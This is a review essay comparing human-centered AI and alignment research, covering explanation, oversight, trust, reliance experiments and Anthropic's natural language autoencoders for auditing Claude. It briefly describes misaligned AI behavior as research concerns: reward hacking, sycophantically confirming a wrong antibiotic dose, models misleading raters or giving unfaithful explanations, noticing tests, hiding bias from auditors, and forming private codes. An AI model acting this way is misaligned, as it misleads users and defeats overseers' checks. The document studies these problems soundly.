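# Human-Centered AI Research and AI Alignment Research: How Their Goals Differ and What They Could Learn from Each Other

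## The two research communities and the words they share

Human-centered AI and AI alignment are two fields of research on making artificial intelligence serve people well. Researchers in human-centered AI judge a system by its effects on the people who use it or live with its decisions, and they design systems with those effects in mind. Much of their work comes from human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems pursue the aims that developers or users intend, including systems that become more capable than the people overseeing them. Both groups write about explanation, oversight and trust, but they often mean different things by these words.

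Suppose a hospital physician asks an AI assistant how much of an antibiotic to give a patient with weak kidneys, and mentions the full adult dose as a first guess. The assistant confirms that dose and fluently justifies it by citing the patient's weight and the severity of the infection. The dose is too high because weak kidneys clear the drug slowly. A human-centered AI researcher would first ask whether the physician is likely to catch the error, and how the display, wording and workload affect that. An alignment researcher would first ask why the model gave that dose, and whether it does the same in cases that nobody checks.

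### Human-centered AI

Before the Second World War, engineers mostly expected people to adapt to machines through skill and training. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026) describes how they began to fit machines to people after the war, and how the discipline of human factors grew out of that work. HCI combined human factors with cognitive psychology and computer science. *What is (H)CI* (Agarwal, Forghani and colleagues, 2026) describes how HCI turned toward ordinary users once computers became small and cheap enough for non-experts, who could choose whether to use them. It also reports that, early on, developers expected speech recognition to make computers easier to use, but the military rejected it completely. Researchers had to learn more about the users and the organization before they could tell what would count as an improvement.

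The best-known statement of the aim of human-centered AI comes from Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who helped build HCI as a field. In 1997 he debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who wanted software agents that take the initiative because they know their user's interests. Shneiderman wanted software that people understand and steer. *Human-Centered AI*, his 2021 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, sums up that position in the slogan "Humans in the group; computers in the loop."

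The argument behind the slogan starts from a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978. It ranks automation in ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human, so more automation always means less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) replaced this scale with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, and argued that designers should usually aim high on both. A phone camera already offers both, since it sets focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands, while the user previews the picture and can touch a different point to focus on.

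Pumps that deliver pain medicine after surgery show all four combinations of low or high automation with low or high human control. A plain morphine drip has little automation and gives the patient no control. A pump that sets doses using body sensors is highly automated, but its sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. A pump with a trigger lets the patient control the doses, and needs a lockout of six to ten minutes between them to prevent an overdose. In the design that Shneiderman favors, the patient squeezes the trigger, sensors and machine learning adjust the dose, and a hospital control center monitors hundreds of pumps.

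Shneiderman grants that combining high human control with high autonomy does not suit every case. An airbag leaves no time for human control, and people who play the piano want to do it themselves. Too much control or too much autonomy is also dangerous. Boeing's designers believed that an automatic system on the 737 MAX could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and pilots were not trained to override it. The framework's weak point is measurement. Shneiderman acknowledges that nobody had an objective measure of control or autonomy, so the claim that both can rise together rests on well-chosen examples.

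Many researchers who use the label do not follow this program. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) treats human-centered AI as an umbrella term and cites a review by Capel and Brereton that sorted the work into four clusters: explainable AI, methods for designing and evaluating AI, human teaming with AI, and ethical AI. Human-centered AI researchers also disagree on basic questions, such as whether a computer can be a teammate. Shneiderman rejects the idea, while Xu accepts AI as a possible collaborator if people keep the final authority.

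Ethical AI is one cluster of four, which fairly represents how human-centered AI relates to AI ethics. The fields overlap, but much of AI ethics concerns people who never use the system. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, point to badly paid workers who label disturbing material for training data, and to the millions of people whose faces developers collect to build facial recognition. A better interface would not help these people. Some HCI questions, such as whether a thermostat gives its owner clear feedback, involve hardly any ethics. In the hospital, an ethicist might ask whose records trained the assistant and whether its errors affect some patients more than others.

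### AI alignment

Alignment research began with arguments about machines that did not exist yet. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1960 that people who build a machine they cannot effectively interrupt need to be sure of the purpose they put into it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) treats this passage as an early version of the alignment problem. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, cites I. J. Good's 1966 warning that a machine able to improve itself could escape human control. In this century, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed these worries into an argument that superintelligent AI could end humanity. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and to the influence of effective altruism, a movement that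 came to treat preventing such catastrophes as a moral priority.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), the first technical agenda that the field widely shared, used an office cleaning robot as its example. Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley argued that researchers don't need to invoke superintelligence to discuss accidents, and that doing so often makes the discussion speculative and imprecise. They defined an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results, and they sorted accidents by where the design went wrong.

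Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning may knock over a vase because that is faster (a negative side effect), or switch off its vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). In other cases the objective is sound but the learning goes wrong. The robot may try a wet mop on an electrical outlet (a failure of safe exploration), or apply habits it learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous. Researchers call this change of setting distributional shift.

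The remaining problem, scalable oversight, matters most for the comparison with human-centered AI. The designer may want the robot to do whatever would please a user who inspected the office for several hours. Nobody can inspect for hours after every training run, so the designer relies on signals that are quick to check, such as whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible. Amodei and colleagues proposed showing the robot its true score on only some attempts, a random 10 percent in one experiment, and having it learn which quick signals predict that score. In 2016 the difficulty was mainly that thorough evaluation took too much time. Alignment researchers have since extended the term to tasks that a human supervisor cannot judge without help, however much time is available.

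Alignment still has no agreed definition, as *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) notes. Ruiqi Zhong's *Explaining AI Alignment as an NLPer* (2023) usefully defines it as the work of making a system fulfill its designer's intended goal, minus the work of making it more capable. Without that exclusion, every gain in accuracy would count as alignment. In the hospital example, the definition separates two possible causes of the error. The model may lack capability because it never learned that weak kidneys call for a lower dose. If it has learned this but confirms the physician's guess anyway, it is misaligned, and better medical knowledge will not fix the error.

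Much of this research now takes place inside the companies that build the largest models. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists Google DeepMind teams for oversight, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and automating alignment research, as well as an exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports a test of models from four companies on more than 300,000 queries that set one value against another. The test found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in the documents that specify how the models should behave. The field is still small. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggests that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts the equivalent of 604 full-time technical staff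 across all organizations.

The founding papers of the two communities do not cite work from each other's fields. Judging by titles, none of the 170 references in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a work of HCI or human factors, and Shneiderman's 2020 paper cites no alignment research. One author, Daniel Weld, appears in both reference lists. Amodei and colleagues cite his 1994 paper with Oren Etzioni, on formalizing Asimov's rule that robots must not harm humans, as an early call for safety work. Shneiderman cites Microsoft's 2019 guidelines for human-AI interaction, which Weld co-wrote. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, whom Shneiderman thanks for comments, also belong to both communities because they design visualizations for people and study the internals of neural networks.

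### How a language model is trained

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It calculates these probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a computer runs the model over an enormous body of text. At each position, it adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. The model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of medicine this way, but it also learns errors, because the procedure rewards likely text whether or not it is true.

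Developers then train the model on examples of good answers, so that it responds to questions instead of merely continuing them. After that comes training on human ratings, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Positive AI* (2023) cites as a success of technical alignment work. The model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. Many such choices train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score $r$. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

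$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean raters are equally likely to choose either answer, and a two-point lead for A means they choose A about 88 percent of the time. The developers fit the scores to the choices raters made. Then the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. People read only a small share of these answers. Developers also use other sources of reward, including automatic checks, such as running a program to see whether it works, and AI raters that apply written principles.

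The ratings, like the happy face of the robot's user, are a signal that is easy to collect. Raters can prefer an answer that merely looks good, which Zhong compares to the halo effect, in which a confident, professional manner makes the content seem correct. If the raters of medical answers do not look up kidney function, they may prefer a fluent answer with the wrong dose to a hesitant one with the right dose, and the reward model will learn to give fluent answers higher scores. It may also learn to favor answers that confirm people's own guesses, which leads to the behavior researchers call sycophancy.

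Zhong uses fallible raters to show how the two communities differ. An HCI researcher might improve the rating task so that people answer more accurately, for instance by showing the dosing table on the screen. Alignment researchers worry more about models getting better at misleading raters during training. Zhong attributes the difference to beliefs about how fast AI will progress. This seems at least partly right, because a dosing table works well only as long as someone knows enough to write it.

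### Explanation, oversight and trust

The assistant's reason for the full dose is plausible, since weight and severity do affect dosing, but it is not faithful if the physician's guess actually produced the answer. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's internal state, and plausibility as how well it fits human intuition. They add intelligibility, meaning how well the intended reader can understand it. An explanation can be faithful without being intelligible, or the reverse, and they argue that a useful one needs enough of both. One test of both is to show people the explanation and ask them to predict the model's output on a new case.

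Pinto and Paquette compare HCI with machine learning in general, where the usual reader of an explanation is an engineer. Alignment researchers adopted the engineer's demand for faithfulness, but their reader is often an auditor, who examines a model for hidden aims or unwanted behavior. The note "check kidney function" could help the physician save the patient even if the model itself ignored the kidneys, but it would mislead the auditor by hiding the fact that the model copies guesses. Pinto and Paquette make plausibility a precondition of intelligibility, and so of usefulness, which suits the physician better than the auditor. A faithful explanation that sounds absurd is often what helps the auditor most, and Pinto and Paquette themselves call it evidence of a problem in the model.

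Researchers in human-centered AI treat oversight as a job that someone does in a working system, and they worry about whether that person has the time, attention and authority to do it. Raji and Dobbe used real accidents to criticize the 2016 agenda on this point. When an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, the safety operator had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture." In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the off switch technically worked, since the driver could have overridden the automation, but the driver was not prepared to act. A physician who approves dozens of doses in a shift is in a similar position.

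In alignment research, oversight primarily means getting correct judgments about what a model does, which developers need to train and test it. Researchers ask who can tell that the dose is wrong, how reliably, and for how many answers. A pharmacist can check one antibiotic, but a plan that combines ten drugs across several specialties may be too complex for any single expert to check. Zhong therefore lists research on splitting hard problems into parts that people can check and on having AI systems find each other's flaws.

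IBM's Watson for cancer care failed by both standards. According to Raji and Dobbe, the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center invested $62 million in it over five years. Privacy law kept the system from using patient records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles as a proxy for clinical experience. When a new drug changed lung cancer treatment based on results that included only four lung cancer patients, Watson did not change its recommendations. The program closed before any physician was confident enough to use it on patients. From such cases, Raji and Dobbe conclude that a technical malfunction alone rarely explains real failures. But they hand-picked a few cases, and no system in those cases outperformed its overseers or hid anything from them, so the conclusion may not apply to the systems that alignment researchers have in mind.

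In many HCI studies, trust is a state of the user. Researchers measure it with questionnaires or by watching how often people follow advice. They aim for appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, rather than simply more trust. Agarwal and colleagues warn that people who come to trust an AI system more may grow overconfident in its output. For alignment researchers, trust in a model has to be based on evidence about its behavior, and a user's confidence doesn't count as evidence. Training a model on user ratings can even raise that confidence without improving the model's behavior, as it would if users gave high ratings to a fluent answer that recommended the wrong dose.

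Shneiderman saw the gap between the two senses and chose the word "trustworthy" because people sometimes trust systems that do not deserve it. He proposed that regulators, auditors, insurers and accident investigators examine products from outside. A hospital can survey its physicians to learn how much they trust the assistant. To learn whether they should trust it, the hospital could test the assistant on the records of a thousand patients with weak kidneys, including a wrong guess in each question. An alignment researcher would still want to know whether the model had detected that it was being tested.

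## Do explanations improve people's decisions? The experiment of Bansal and colleagues

Designers who want a physician to catch a wrong dose often add an explanation to the AI's advice, expecting a sound reason to reassure the physician and a poor one to raise suspicion. By 2020 several studies seemed to support this, because people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in almost every study, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people looking for fake reviews were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time. People in such studies can improve just by agreeing with the AI more often, whether or not they understand its reasons.

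### People and an AI of equal skill

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether a beer review or a book review was mostly positive, or answered multiple-choice logic questions like those used in American law school admissions. In pilot studies, people working alone scored 87 percent on the beer reviews, 85 percent on the book reviews and 67 percent on the law questions. The AI scored 84 percent on each set of reviews and 65 percent on the law questions.

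The team recruited 1,626 crowd workers and kept about 100 in each condition after screening. Each worker judged 50 reviews or answered 20 law questions, and learned after each answer whether it was right. Workers on the review tasks earned an extra bonus only if they got more than 90 percent right, so they could not earn it by copying the AI.

Some participants worked alone. Others saw a recommendation from the AI, called Marvin, and its confidence score. The rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation consisted of highlighted words. One version highlighted only words that supported Marvin's answer, and another also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer. A third, adaptive version highlighted the opposing words only when Marvin's confidence was low. In case the automatic highlights were poor, one of the researchers also chose phrases by hand. No automatic method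 produced reasonable explanations for the law questions, so the researchers wrote an argument for every possible answer themselves.

On beer reviews, people alone scored 82 percent in the main experiment. They scored 89 percent when they saw Marvin's answer and confidence, and 88 percent when supporting words were also highlighted. No kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate than the answer and confidence alone in any of the three tasks. Average accuracy combined two effects, however. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining Marvin's answer made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong, which raised their accuracy when Marvin was right and lowered it when Marvin was wrong.

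Book reviews were a partial exception, where explanations raised people's accuracy by 5 percent when Marvin was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes themselves and learned to rely on Marvin less. One participant stopped taking Marvin's advice after following it resulted in two wrong answers.

Better explanations did not solve the problem, although people liked them. On beer reviews, 70 percent of those who saw the hand-picked adaptive highlights called Marvin's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only the confidence score, but the first group's decisions were no more accurate. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations should inform readers instead of convincing them. The Epistemic Decisions Lab (2026) at Northwestern University has since described a method based on a similar idea, which highlights information the person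 is missing. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the crowd workers who read beer reviews in their 2020 experiment may behave differently from physicians choosing doses.

### When a team beats both of its members

Bansal and colleagues judged each team by complementarity. A team passes this test if it is more accurate than the better of its two members:

$$C = A_{\text{team}} - \max(A_{\text{human}}, A_{\text{AI}})$$

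Here $A$ is accuracy, and a positive $C$ means that people and AI together achieve something neither could alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks, including identifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews, with an AI that was equally accurate on each. The table compares its results with those for beer reviews with a confidence score.

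| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over people | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% | +7 | +5 |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |

The hotel reviews show why the choice of baseline matters. People gained the most from AI help on this task, but the AI would have done better alone.

The maximum $C$ depends on how often people and the AI make the same mistakes. On beer reviews, people erred 18 percent of the time and Marvin 16 percent. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 3 percent of reviews ($0.18 \times 0.16$). A team that always chose the right answer when the person and Marvin disagreed would then score 97 percent. The actual teams scored 89 percent, so there may have been plenty of room for an explanation to help.

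Vaccaro and colleagues also pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each difference in standard deviations to combine tasks with different scoring. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Teams tended to pass the complementarity test when the people were better than the AI, and to fail it when the AI was better. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Explanations made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to give them less attention.

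An organization may have reason to keep the person even when $C$ is negative. Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation. A hospital that must keep a physician in charge has good reason to care about the gain over the physician alone.

### How to count overreliance

Accuracy, even in the complementarity test, doesn't distinguish between two kinds of error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. To measure each, researchers have to separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong.

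Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did this with answers written by a language model. They asked 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered each question and was wrong half the time. Every participant saw each type of response once, so the published percentages can be converted into counts. The following counts are for responses without links to sources.

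| Theta's answer | Explanation | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | No | 207 | 101 |
| Right | Yes | 241 | 67 |
| Wrong | No | 241 | 67 |
| Wrong | Yes | 255 | 53 |

Explanations reduced underreliance, the share of the AI's right answers that people rejected, from 101 of 308 (33 percent) to 67 of 308 (22 percent). They also raised overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted, from 78 to 83 percent. Because the questions had only two answers, anyone who rejected a wrong answer was right. Participants therefore got 274 of 616 questions right without explanations (44 percent) and 294 with them (48 percent), so the explanations helped on average.

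The same arithmetic works for any task with two options. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $r$ the share of its right answers that people accept, and $w$ the share of its wrong answers that they accept:

$$A_{\text{team}} = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

An explanation improves average accuracy whenever $a$ times the rise in $r$ exceeds $(1-a)$ times the rise in $w$. Suppose an AI is right 90 percent of the time, and its explanations raise the acceptance of right answers by 3 points and of wrong answers by 20. Average accuracy still rises by 0.7 points. As an AI becomes more accurate, its users' average accuracy depends less on how they handle its mistakes.

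These counts can overstate the AI's influence, because a person who accepts a wrong answer may have believed it beforehand. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so some of the 78 percent probably reflects misconceptions that participants already held. To separate the AI's influence from people's own errors, researchers need to know what people would have answered without the AI.

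### Helping people notice a mistake

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared people who had AI help with people who had none. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly in three quarters of the meals. On the meals the AI got wrong, people without its help picked the right ingredient 49 percent of the time. People who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away picked the right ingredient only 8 percent of the time and followed the wrong suggestion 64 percent of the time.

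Three other designs encouraged people to think first by making them choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. With these designs, people followed the wrong suggestion 48 percent of the time and found the right ingredient 27 percent of the time. They did much better than with plain explanations, but they would still have done better on these meals with no AI at all.

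Across all meals, people found the right ingredient about as often with the think-first designs (57 percent) as with plain explanations (56 percent), which suggests that the think-first designs also led people to turn down some good advice. People also found these designs more complex. Across all the designs with AI help, people who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose between these interfaces by asking users which they preferred could easily pick the one that left users most exposed to the AI's errors.

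Another popular remedy is to use a model simple enough for people to understand completely. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with 3,800 people in four experiments on apartment prices. In most of them, the model used either two facts about an apartment (its floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw the full pricing formula, while others saw only the predicted price. Both versions of the model almost always predicted the same price for a given apartment, so any difference in behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

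People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting the model's price. The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. But in three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers drew attention away from the odd floor plan. When they added a warning about the unusual combination of rooms, the difference essentially disappeared.

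It was also absent from the experiment in which people wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, which fits Buçinca and colleagues' results. That experiment used a finer measure than acceptance, called weight of advice. If $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $m$ the model's prediction and $u_2$ the revised estimate, then

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

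Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and changes the estimate to $1.3 million has a weight of 0.75. This measure does not include agreement that existed before the advice arrived, unlike a count of how often people agreed with Theta's wrong answers. The weight did not differ significantly between the simple, visible model and the complex, hidden one.

### Do the older results hold for language models?

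Kim and colleagues found the same central result as Bansal and colleagues: Theta's explanations raised the acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as Marvin's had. They also found two features that lowered the acceptance of wrong answers. When answers came without an explanation, links to sources lowered the acceptance of wrong answers from 78 to 68 percent and raised the acceptance of right ones from 67 to 73 percent, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. And when an explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself, 70 percent of people accepted the answer, compared with 83 percent when the explanation was consistent. A model that learns to write more coherently would remove this clue without becoming more accurate.

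Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them to check. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. According to the accuracy figures in the paper, people who saw only the answer accepted 61 percent of the right ones and 53 percent of the wrong ones. With an explanation in favor of the answer, these figures rose to 75 and 58 percent. With arguments for and against it, they were 68 and 47 percent. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided version helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the model's raw reasoning judged just as many answers correctly (60 percent) and mainly differed in accepting more answers, both right and wrong. With 25 people per group, small differences could be due to chance.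 The two-sided version looks most useful where accepting an error is worse than rejecting a good answer.

Palod and colleagues report "false trust," the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It differs from overreliance and depends heavily on how often the AI errs. It was 42 percent among people who read the raw reasoning. If these people's rates of accepting right answers and wrong answers stayed the same but the AI was wrong only 5 percent of the time, false trust would be about 4 percent, even though they would be no better at spotting errors.

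The newest meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), is harder to reconcile with the older results. It used AI agents to find experiments on generative AI and extract results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35, in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone). This time, however, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone.

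That need not contradict Bansal and colleagues. In the decision experiments that tested the AI alone, it was better than people on average. When the AI is better, anything that makes people agree with it more often tends to raise their accuracy. The agents recorded overall performance, but not how people responded to wrong advice. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that experiments with explanations may differ from the others in ways that account for the result.

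### Explanations that help and are false

An alignment researcher would object that none of these experiments checks whether the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. The explanations for Marvin's law questions could not have done so, because the researchers wrote them without any input from the model. Readers still responded to them much as they did to the highlights on beer reviews, which a program had computed from the model's behavior. Kim and colleagues explicitly define an explanation as a case for the answer, whether or not it describes how the model got there. Auditors need to know whether it does, but they cannot count on being able to tell. Palod and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw one response at a time rated unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than faithful ones.

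Developers can also make explanations misleading on purpose. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) describes a developer who finds that a model for predicting income is biased. The developer retrains the model to hide the bias from standard explanation methods instead of removing it, and the model's accuracy stays almost the same. The paper shows that leading methods of the time were vulnerable to this. Alignment researchers worry that a model could learn during training to make explanations misleading, even if no developer intends it.

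An ordinary user study would probably miss such a model. Researchers have to know the right answers to score the participants, so they can only include cases that someone has already checked. A model could explain itself honestly on those cases and misleadingly on others. It might even get a better result by misleading people throughout, because if 90 percent of its answers were right, false but persuasive explanations could raise its users' average accuracy, as in the calculation above.

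HCI researchers can argue convincingly that even a faithful explanation fails if people misread it. The apartment formula was completely faithful because it was the model itself. People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting the model's output, which is the test Pinto and Paquette use. But people who could see the formula were worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment than people who couldn't.

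Experts, too, can fail to question a model when its explanations look odd. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, who worked on the apartment and Theta experiments, describes a 2020 study of data scientists by Kaur and colleagues in her talk *We Need a Human-Centered Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning*. One participant saw a chart in which being exactly 38 years old had the strongest positive effect on income, could not say why, and decided that it made sense. The researchers also surveyed 197 data scientists and gave some of them charts with deliberately altered values. This group was less confident that the explanations were reasonable, but no more suspicious of the model or the tool.

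Alignment researchers cannot avoid this problem by writing explanations for auditors instead of users. An auditor may also believe a wrong explanation, even one drawn directly from a model's activations.

### Testing readers with errors planted in advance

The most useful habit alignment researchers could take from this work is measuring what readers do when the explanation is wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to do this. The researchers took sound written reasoning about the morality of pictured scenes and introduced a contradiction, an invented detail or an omission into some of the texts. Each of 800 people read one text and said whether it contained an error. Readers flagged 69 percent of the texts with contradictions, 66 percent of those with inventions and 39 percent of those with omissions. They also flagged 16 percent of the sound texts,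 so even the figure for omissions overstates how many readers found what was missing. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but did not change their stated trust in the system.

This design avoids part of the alignment objection, because the researchers know which explanations are defective without having to trust the model. Park and colleagues cite both HCI experiments on reliance, including those of Bansal and Buçinca, and tests of whether written reasoning is faithful. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites both a paper on sycophancy and experiments on AI advice. So researchers who study reliance on language models, at least, have begun to use work from both fields.

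Researchers could apply the method to an alignment audit by training a hidden behavior into a model. They would give some auditors correct explanations of the model's behavior, some altered explanations, and some none. They would then report how often auditors found the hidden behavior, accepted altered explanations, and rejected correct ones. Omissions deserve the most attention because Park and colleagues found them to be the most common error in the reasoning that models actually write, and AI judges, like people, were worst at catching them. For example, the assistant's justification for the antibiotic dose omits the physician's guess.

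## Natural language autoencoders: explanations for the auditors of a model

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that gives auditors English descriptions of the internal state of its Claude models. Another model writes the descriptions.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to activations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes at each step. Older tools, such as sparse autoencoders, break an activation into a weighted sum of learned features. Someone then has to work out what each feature means, usually by reading texts in which it is strong. A natural language autoencoder avoids this work by describing the activation in words. If the hospital assistant recommends the full dose and cites the patient's weight, an auditor could read descriptions of its activations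 and look for any mention of the physician's guess.

### From numbers to text and back

The method starts from three copies of one model. The target model stays unchanged and supplies activations, which are lists of numbers, from one layer, typically about two thirds of the way through. The activation verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description four or five short paragraphs long. The activation reconstructor estimates the original activation from this description alone.

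Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the researchers have no answer key for grading the descriptions. They grade the reconstruction instead. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $AR(z)$ the rebuilt activation, training minimizes the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt numbers:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

To report progress, the researchers compare this error with the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

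$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2\right]}$$

FVE, the fraction of variance explained, is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average and 1 for a perfect one. The autoencoders in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8, so the text loses 20 to 40 percent of the variance.

At each training step, the verbalizer writes descriptions, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the kind that led to accurate reconstructions. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions to reproduce the original numbers more closely. Both need initial training before this, because a language model given an activation in its prompt for the first time responds with nonsense. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and list what a language model "must be thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to write these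 lists from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the lists. This initial training alone produced a score of 0.3 to 0.4.

### Why an accurate reconstruction can come from false sentences

The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even to be in English, so the verbalizer and the reconstructor could develop a private code. Something like this happened in early runs without the preparation stage, when some descriptions turned into garbled text while the score went up. The preparation stage and a penalty for drifting too far keep the text readable. To look for a subtler code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructor did nearly as well with the altered versions, which suggests that it relies mainly on their ordinary meaning.

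But a sentence with an ordinary meaning can still be false. The verbalizer claimed that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the passage did not name. The claim was wrong, but it indicated the right country, period and kind of writing, all of which could help the reconstructor. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction most, deleting false claims related to the passage harmed it less, and deleting unrelated false claims harmed it least. So the objective favors true claims on average, but it also rewards false ones that carry useful information. The differences were too noisy to use for checking any single claim. Reconstruction improved throughout training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

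Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it could also infer something plausible that the activation does not contain. The preparation stage may encourage this, since it taught the verbalizer to imitate Claude's speculation about what a model would be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this training introduced unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

They do have evidence that some descriptions capture things that affect the output. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it." At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse," "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese." They rebuilt one activation from the original description and another from the edited one, then added the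 difference to the model's own activation. When they added enough of it, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse." The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd. The original description also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the prompt.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

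Anthropic used the method in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. One version replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka, and the descriptions referred to Russian even before that word. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This kind of result is the most convincing in the paper because the researchers used the descriptions only to form a hypothesis, which they then confirmed in the training data.

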